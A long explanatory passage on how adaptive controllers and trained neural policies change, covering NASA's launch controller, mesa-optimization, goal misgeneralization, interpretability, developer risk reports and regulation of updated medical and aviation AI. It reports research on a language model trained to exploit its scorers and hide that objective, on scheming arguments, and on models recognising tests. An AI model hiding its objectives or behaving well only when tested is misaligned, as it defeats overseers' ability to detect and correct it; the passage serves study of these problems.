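The vibration term comes partly from the X-15's MH-96, but the rocket's designers made it a rule not to raise the gain to the edge of oscillation. Their controller starts from gains that engineers have already tested and returns to them when the trouble is over. In early versions, the multiplier was limited to between 0.5 and 2, which matches a common guideline for how much gain error a conventional controller should tolerate. With these limits, the adaptive part was too weak to take the rocket far from its tested behaviour,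 so the controller did not need a separate fallback.

Even then, verification took years. VanZwieten and colleagues had to check that the multiplier could not destabilise the rocket by changing continually within its limits, since the usual stability margins apply only to a constant gain. They could apply the standard kind of stability proof to the error term and the multiplier's return to 1. They had no such proof for the vibration term, so they relied on approximate methods and on simulations designed to make the system fail. The simulations suggested that adaptation nearly doubled the stability margins.

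In 2013 NASA had tested the controller across 95 trajectories on an F-18 that imitated the rocket's slow pitching. In one test, engineers deliberately made the controller excite a real bending vibration in the fuselage. The multiplier fell and the vibration died down, but the multiplier overshot and the vibration returned. Miller also describes a conflict with manual steering. When a failure called for tighter control and the pilot moved the stick more aggressively, the controller treated those movements as vibration and reduced the gain, which worked against the pilot.

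The controller was active on Artemis I, the rocket's uncrewed first flight, on 16 November 2022, from lift-off until the main engines shut down. The multipliers stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw for about 20 seconds as the boosters burned out, when engineers had expected more activity. The controller was more active in roll than simulations had predicted, and a later analysis attributed this to friction in the bearings that let the engines swivel. The flight is good evidence that the controller does no harm on a normal launch, but nothing went wrong that would have tested whether it could save a rocket in trouble.

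Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon, according to NASA. The adaptive controller probably flew on this mission. Hawkins and Ahmad wrote in *Guidance Modifications and Enhancements for Space Launch System Block-1* (2020) that the guidance and control algorithms would be largely similar for the two missions, and NASA's 2026 list of notable changes to the rocket does not mention the controller. However, the designers deliberately made it possible to switch the adaptation off, so it is less certain that the adaptation was active.

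## What trained neural policies contain, 2015 to 2026

While NASA's engineers were cutting their adaptive controllers down to one or two parameters per axis, machine-learning researchers were training controllers with far more parameters than anyone could read. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published a neural network design that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score, without being given the rules or examples of good play.

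### Training by reward alone

DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One common version works like this:

1. The network receives an observation and gives each available action a probability.
2. The system picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The environment responds with a new observation and sometimes a reward.
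3. After many such steps, training adjusts every parameter θ.

The adjustment follows the rule

change in θ = α × (reward received − reward expected) × (change in the log-probability of the action per unit of θ)

where α sets the speed of learning. If an action led to more reward than expected, it becomes more probable, and if it led to less, it becomes less probable. A part of the system called the critic supplies the expected reward. The part that chooses the actions, which is the policy itself, is the actor.

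NVIDIA trained its steering network to match a human driver's command on every frame. A game-playing network may instead receive a single reward at the end of a level, which does not constrain how the network reaches its decisions. If two reward functions give the same value in every situation that comes up in training, they produce the same updates, so the training record cannot show which one the finished network will follow when they disagree.

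*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent could competently do either.

### The 2019 argument about learned search

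Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with optimizers, which they define as systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer by this definition, because the person who designed it did the searching.

Training is a search through possible parameter settings. Hubinger and colleagues argued that it might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans. They named such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Programmers write the objective for training but not the network's own objective, which only has to produce good results during training. In unfamiliar conditions, the network might therefore plan skilfully towards something its programmers did not want.

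Their main reason for expecting this is that search copes well with variety. Suppose that training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. There are N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Building a search procedure worth x bits costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest of the training is spread across the N situations. Each situation then benefits by

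(P − f(x)) / N + x

More search is worthwhile as long as the next bit of it costs less than N bits of training. To put numbers on this, let P be 10,000 and suppose that f(x) = x²:

| Number of situations | Best amount of search (bits) | Benefit per situation without search | Benefit with the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 505 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

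With two situations, search is hardly worth having. With 200, the best strategy is to spend all the training on search.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each situation needs its own policy. Most of what works for driving on one road also works on the next, so N may be much smaller than the number of situations. The computing time available for each decision also limits x. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that many of its simplifications are questionable.

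"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also argues that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Other pressures work against learned search. A penalty on running time favours ready-made rules of thumb, and gradient descent may not arrive at a search procedure because it improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless. The paper takes the view that no system in 2019 contained a dangerous learned search, and says it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

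The main objection is that a long list of possible designs is not evidence about which one training will find. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made it in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to a later and stronger claim, that advanced AIs may scheme against their developers because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. They argued that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work on new data, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. Yet trained networks often do work on new data.

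Hubinger answered that the count should cover parameter settings rather than functions, because many settings can produce the same function and training is more likely to find a function that many settings produce. This is a better way to count, but nobody can do it for a large network, so it does not settle how likely a bad goal is. The objection is weaker against the 2019 paper's narrower claim that varied tasks favour search. Researchers can test that claim by looking inside networks.

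### A competent policy with the wrong target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a problem very like the red-door problem in real networks. One test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

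Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout. Moving the coin was an environment shift, and it revealed that the agent was pursuing a target nobody had specified. This was not drift, because the agent's parameters had not changed since the end of training.

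Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect, so the critic assigned high value to the end wall. The researchers then made that wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor and critic had learned different wrong targets from the same reward.

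In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the reward required the agent to favour colour over shape, though an engineer might have guessed that it would.

When an agent fails at its task, Langosco and colleagues assess whether it was pursuing the wrong goal by comparing two explanations of its path: that it was heading for some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that moved toward the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

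The problem was easy to fix in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the result, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports fixing an agent that had already learned the wrong target by training it further on the new levels without any information about reward. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within one corner region, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

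These remedies take little effort for someone who already knows which correlation to break. Langosco and colleagues knew which one to break because they had created it. NVIDIA's engineers had not expected their network to respond to roadside bushes, so they would have had no reason to vary them.

Langosco and colleagues point out that the CoinRun result is not evidence of learned search. A policy can run right and jump over obstacles without planning.

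### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned to play Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes, over 250 million moves of training. The agent had no built-in planner or model of the game. It had three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it ran three rounds of computation before each move.

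Agents of this design solve more levels when they have extra time before the first move. This suggests planning, but a collection of rules of thumb might have the same effect, so Bush and colleagues examined the agents' internal workings.

They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. To look for this information, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers stored in a network and computes a score for each possible answer:

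score for answer k = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for one square, and wₖ is a list of 32 weights that the researchers fit to examples. The probe has one such list for each of the five answers, or 160 weights in total, which is too few to compute much by itself.

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that received only the board. Probes that also read the neighbouring squares did only slightly better, so the agent stored the information about each square at that square.

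The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that would not work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows better matched what it did afterwards.

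A probe can find information that a network stores but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the stored numbers and watched what the agent did. In levels they built with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The change counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of a similar size.

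| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the stored plans affect behaviour, especially in the third layer. The evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. Random weights had a surprisingly large average effect, but that effect varied greatly from one random set to another.

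The agent's training history fits the same explanation. Bush and colleagues examined copies of the network saved after every million moves, up to 50 million. Extra thinking time reliably improved the copies' performance only once the probes could decode their plans well.

The experiment used 200 test levels of each type, but these were rotations and reflections of 25 hand-made ones. The plans were unusually easy to find because the network's layout matched the board square for square. The researchers looked only for concepts they had thought of in advance, and the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

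*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) worked out part of the planning mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some channels store the planned direction of movement, and certain groups of weights extend a path from one square to the next.

The Sokoban agent showed that training can produce search without anyone building it in, as Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019. But it used its plans to solve the puzzle, as its trainers intended, and nobody isolated a separate objective inside it. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong target, but nobody has shown that it used search. Neither study found what the 2019 paper warned about, which was learned search directed at an unintended objective.

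### What continued training does to a network

Researchers tested the CoinRun and Sokoban networks after training had ended. Networks that keep training can gradually lose the ability to learn, a different problem from the drift of the adaptive autopilots.

Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two categories of picture. Although the tasks did not get harder, the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The *Nature* paper found similar losses in a simulated walking robot when the floor's friction kept changing, the kind of change online learning is meant to handle.

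Two things happened inside the networks as they declined. More and more units became inactive, and the weights grew. A common type of unit computes

output = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is its input, w its weights and b a constant. If w · x + b is negative for every input, the output is always zero. A small change in w then makes no difference to the output, so gradient descent leaves the unit alone, and it may stay inactive for good. Large weights are a separate concern, because they often accompany unstable learning.

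Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error. Their version also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the network, and regularly replaces a very small fraction of the least useful units with new ones. A new unit starts with no influence on the output, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the tests.

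Later work suggests that the warning signs are less dependable than they first appeared. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared eight training methods on a similar series of picture tasks, and the two methods with the most inactive units ended up with the smallest weights. All the methods used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, much like the leakage in an adaptive controller. An inactive unit receives no corrections to oppose the pull, so its weights shrink. An engineer who monitored only the size of the weights could easily have missed the problem. In another comparison from the same paper, ordinary training left 50% of units inactive, and a method designed to recycle inactive units left 62%.

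Continual backpropagation also makes inspection harder. If training keeps replacing units, a description of what each unit did last month may no longer be true.

### Why units are hard to read

Even in a network that has stopped changing, a single unit seldom represents a single feature, because networks often spread one feature over many units and use each unit for many features. When a network stores more features than it has units, researchers call this sharing of units superposition.

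A small example shows how it is possible. Take two units and three features, and represent each feature by a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

feature A = (1, 0)
feature B = (−0.5, 0.87)
feature C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can check for a feature by multiplying the units' activity by the feature's direction and treating any negative result as zero. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). The check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C each give −0.5, which counts as zero, so in this case two units store three features without error.

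The scheme works only while the features are rare. If B and C are present together, each appears at half strength. If all three are present, the activities cancel and the network detects none of them. An engineer who looks at the units one at a time will also struggle to tell the features apart, because the first unit responds to all three.

Probing avoids this problem by looking for a direction instead of a unit, as Bush and colleagues did, but the researcher has to know what to look for. Ablation means disabling part of the network, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measuring the damage. Thompson used a form of ablation when he clamped cells in his evolved circuit. As with that circuit, disabling one part at a time can mislead, because other parts of a neural network may compensate.

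Feature extraction tries to find the directions without a list of guesses. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity g as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It makes the following quantity as small as possible:

|g − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Each d is a direction, and each a is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. The first term penalizes inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalizes long ones. In the example above, a good autoencoder would recover the directions of A, B and C from the activity of the two units. The engineers choose λ and the number of directions, so the list of features depends partly on their choices. Someone then has to work out what each direction means, often by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly.

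### Where inspection works and where it fails

The most complete explanations cover very small networks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) explains how one network learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network represented each number as sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combined them using trigonometric identities. It still worked when the researchers removed everything except those frequencies, but failed when they removed the frequencies themselves.

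*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for large models. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find this objective without being told what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

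The 2019 paper was about this kind of wrong target, and internal access clearly helped teams find it. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so feature extraction was not the only reason they succeeded. The organisers had also planted the objective, and teams look harder when they know there is something to find.

The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests of a kind missing from the detector's training data. A plain linear probe did this almost perfectly. Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and later argued, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that interpretability should be judged by whether it solves practical problems. *Understanding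 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field's value for AI safety, takes that essay into account.

The result means that a readable list of features can leave out information the network uses. Features can still be useful for exploration, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is supposed to detect, and these don't exist for problems nobody has thought of.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability research has mostly described what trained networks have learned, with less work on how and why their mechanisms form. Without that knowledge, engineers can't predict from a training plan what structure will result, so they have to inspect the network again after every round of training.

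### What developers can show about their own models

By 2026 the largest developers were publishing formal arguments that their models were safe enough to use. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

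Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, each worded no more strongly than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of the models themselves.

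Combining weak evidence is reasonable if the pieces are independent. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be misaligned as not, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound. Four independent pieces reduce the probability of misalignment to 1 in 82. If they overlap so much that they count as only two, the probability is 1 in 10. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic's starting point would be different. Some overlap is likely. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could distort both the current assessment and the experience with earlier models.

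The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as the report claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

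The review was fairly brief. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The criticism is therefore credible, within the limits of that evidence.

Hubinger, who by then worked at Anthropic, had taken a similar position the year before. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under the username evhub (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

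An assurance based on models' limited capability lasts only until models become more capable. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

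## Freezing, approved updates and retesting, 2012 to 2026

METR's reviews covered the models Anthropic had in July 2026. A safety test describes the version tested, so the simplest way to keep the result valid is to stop changing the system.

### The case for leaving a working system alone

Suppose a medical device has handled 30,000 cases without a serious failure. If the cases were typical and independent, a standard statistical rule gives a serious failure rate below about 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. After an update that could affect any of those cases, the count starts again from zero.

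With hand-written software, engineers can often avoid this by showing that a change to one part cannot affect another, for example that a new font on the screen does not alter the dose calculation. They can rarely show this for learned systems, because a trained model mixes its inputs together, and a change to one can alter how the model uses all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this entanglement, or the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

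For example, a model might estimate a temperature from two equally good sensors, each with a weight of 0.5. Someone then replaces the first sensor with one whose errors are half as large. The best weights are proportional to 1/(error size)², so retraining changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. The second sensor now counts for much less, although it has not changed. The estimates are better on average, but if the first sensor later starts reading 10 degrees too high, the estimate will be 8 degrees too high, instead of 5 with the old weights.

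Retraining NVIDIA's steering network could shift any of its weights in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how this affects certification. Aircraft engineers normally trace each detailed requirement back to the one above it. Training breaks these links, because nobody can trace a single weight to anything the aircraft is supposed to do. An engineer therefore can't show on paper that an update leaves a function unaffected, and has to test that function again.

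People may also propose updates for poor reasons. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out that manufacturers have sometimes changed products to extend a patent, to sell a supposedly better version, or to make comparison harder for competitors.

The case for freezing is strongest when a system works well, its surroundings hardly change, and its failures are rare but severe.

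### What happens to a frozen system

Surroundings usually do change, and entanglement then works against the frozen system too, as happened to the mammography AI after the scanner's software update.

Davis and colleagues measured a slower decline in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop a kidney injury, using admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, mainly because the injury had become less common. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this error. It grew steadily in the regression models and stayed small in the neural network and in a model built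 from many decision trees.

Some decay seems to be common. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure counts small declines as well as large ones, so it measures only how often models decay.

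None of these models was a controller. Feedback corrects some of a controller's errors, and the fixed controller in Landau and colleagues' simulations kept working despite a large change in its plant. A frozen controller designed with plenty of margin may therefore last longer than a frozen predictor.

### When a change requires new approval

The FAA's AI roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A manufacturer may retrain a learned system on flight data, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated. The manufacturer also has to consider, at the start, the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would deal with the problem through the monitoring programme it already uses for other aircraft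 systems. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set binding rules.

The US Department of Defense has a similar requirement for weapons with autonomous functions in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. A weapon that changes after its initial operational testing must undergo further testing, including when machine learning changes its operating state. Testers must confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and identify any new operating states. The requirement suits software that has a list of states, such as "searching" and "tracking". A neural network may have no such list, so testers could miss a new behaviour that does not look like a new state. A weapon that learned continuously would also need continuous retesting, which is a strong practical reason to freeze it.

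The European Union's AI Act requires a "high-risk" system to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company sells it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

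The FDA also generally requires new approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or that alters its intended use. These thresholds spare regulators from reviewing trivial changes, but they also let a company make a series of small changes without triggering a review.

### Changes approved in advance

Separate approval for each retraining would make frequent updates impractical. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed reviewing a manufacturer's future changes together with the original device, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022. The agency calls the document a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain:

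1. a description of each planned change
2. a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the cumulative effect of all the changes.

The FDA's August 2025 version has the same title and recommends the same three parts. Manufacturers may depart from the guidance, but they must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need new approval, and the FDA can seize devices that deviate from their plans.

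A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, compatibility with more cameras or scanners, and some changes in use, such as better performance for a subgroup of the original patients. It cannot change the intended use. The FDA wants a plan to include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update.

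Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. In subgroups of patients, it could do no worse than the previous version, within a set margin.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a comparable exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this documentation has to be. The Act's concept of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law. The FDA's guidance includes worked scenarios for six hypothetical devices, which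 give manufacturers a much clearer idea of which changes qualify.

Few manufacturers use the American plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. According to Eglovitch (*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026), they suggested that unidentified barriers were limiting manufacturers' use of the plans.

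Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which 22 dated from 2025. That leaves at most 12 from 2024, fewer than the 15 in the first paper, so the two studies must have counted differently. The FDA's records may partly explain the difference, since its database and the device's own summary disagreed for 9 of the 34. On any of these counts, the great majority of devices have no plan.

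### Learning during use

A pre-approved plan works most easily when people make each update and test it before release. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. Updates may differ between hospitals, so one approved device may end up in many versions. But according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation.

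Aviation regulators are more cautious. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a system that learns in flight, so the safety case would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats this as a research problem and suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. Its European counterpart, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 that covers only models whose parameters are frozen at approval, which would have excluded the network on NASA's F-15.

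The AI Act permits high-risk systems to keep learning during use, but Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that do so to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Such a loop could form around a hospital alarm. The alarm sounds, a nurse treats the patient, and the emergency never happens. If the hospital's records label this a false alarm, retraining will teach the system to stay silent the next time. Feng and colleagues describe a related problem with a blood test for cancer. The result affects what doctors and patients do next, so it may be impossible to find out what would have happened without it.

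These EU provisions do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. For uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the obligations begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption gives companies a legal reason to leave old systems as they are, whether or not those systems still work well.

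The amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to copy a list of the Act's requirements into machinery law instead. The list includes the section with the rule on feedback loops but leaves out Article 43. Machinery law has its own definition of substantial modification, so a factory robot and a medical device that learn in the same way may need new assessments at different points.

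All these rules assume that somebody can be held responsible for a system's current state. The FAA assigns that responsibility to the designer. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that learning during use would weaken this arrangement, because users with little expertise could permanently change a system without intending to. In one example, an insurance agent's ordinary use of a tool gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent causes the change, but the developer is much better placed to prevent it.

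### A patient monitor that retrains every month

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors signals such as blood pressure and oxygen level in intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining that reduces false alarms, provided that sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the device detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

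The FDA leaves the figures blank, so this example assumes 90% sensitivity at approval, a margin of 2 percentage points, monthly retraining by the manufacturer and no measurement error. The table applies the FDA's reasoning to some possible updates.

| Proposed update | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, sensitivity 89% | Released without new approval |
| Fewer false alarms, sensitivity 87% | Fails, and the manufacturer withholds it |
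| Same accuracy, but the device can now predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Needs new approval |
| Fewer false alarms and better sensitivity, but the manufacturer labelled the test data by a method that was not in the plan | Needs new approval |
| Works with a new type of sensor | Needs new approval unless the plan covers that type |
| Extended to patients outside the original intended use | Needs new approval |

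The manufacturer can release the first update even though it makes the device slightly worse at detecting emergencies, but needs new approval to release the fourth, which appears to improve the device in both respects. Requiring approval is reasonable because the FDA reviewed the test method along with the plan and has no basis for trusting results from a different method. As a result, however, the plan restricts the manufacturer's procedure more tightly than the device's performance.

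### How permitted losses add up

Feng and colleagues formalise this kind of rule. Let m(f) be the performance of version f on some measure, and let ε be the permitted loss on that measure. A new version f′ is an acceptable replacement if

m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one

Much depends on which version is used as f. Suppose each monthly update slightly reduces false alarms but lowers sensitivity by half a percentage point. The manufacturer could produce this effect without any learning, by raising the alarm threshold a little each month.

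| Month | Sensitivity | Acceptable compared with the previous version | Acceptable compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 87.5% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 84% | Yes | No |

If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, every update passes, but after a year the device misses 16 emergencies in 100 instead of 10. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the last and still pass. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that did not limit the overall error rate.

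The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. In the example, this would stop the decline at 88%. It is a good safeguard, but losses can still occur in several ways.

A device can lose improvements gained after approval. If early updates raised its sensitivity to 95%, later ones could lower it by half a percentage point a month for 14 months, to 88%, and pass both comparisons every time.

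Bad updates can also pass by chance. Suppose that each test has a 5% chance of accepting an update that is just outside the margin. If the manufacturer submits one such update every month and tests it on fresh data, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Over five years it is 95%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same general point, that errors from repeated tests can accumulate and let performance deteriorate gradually. Reusing test data creates another problem, because developers gradually learn what will pass.

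Environment shift can lower the standard that a new version must meet. Suppose the hospital's patients change, and the original device would detect only 80% of emergencies among them. A new version that detects 79% is within 2 points of the original, yet it misses more than twice as many emergencies as the device did at approval. The new version would fail a fixed minimum of 88%, similar to Fibresolve's fixed targets, but only if the manufacturer tested it on current patients.

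Averages can hide a large loss in a small group. If sensitivity falls by 15 points for a tenth of emergencies and stays the same for the rest, overall sensitivity drops by only 1.5 points. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will evaluate high-risk subgroups, though manufacturers still have to identify the right subgroups.

The feedback loop in the hospital alarm is harder to detect than any of these. If the records wrongly label successful alarms as false, the test data will contain the same mistake as the training data. The device could then get worse at preventing emergencies while its measured performance improves.

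Feng and colleagues' remedy for chance errors is to share the permitted error across the whole series of updates, instead of allowing 5% for each one. In simulations, their methods controlled bio-creep while still approving most of the updates that helped. But the researchers assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same, and changes in these are much of the reason for updating a device. The 2020 paper addressed the harder case in which conditions change.

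### What regulators say about gradual decline

The FDA recommends that a plan assess the cumulative effect of the changes it covers, and expects manufacturers to monitor devices after each update. It also asks manufacturers what will trigger retraining, how they will detect falling performance in subgroups, and whether they can return a device to an earlier version.

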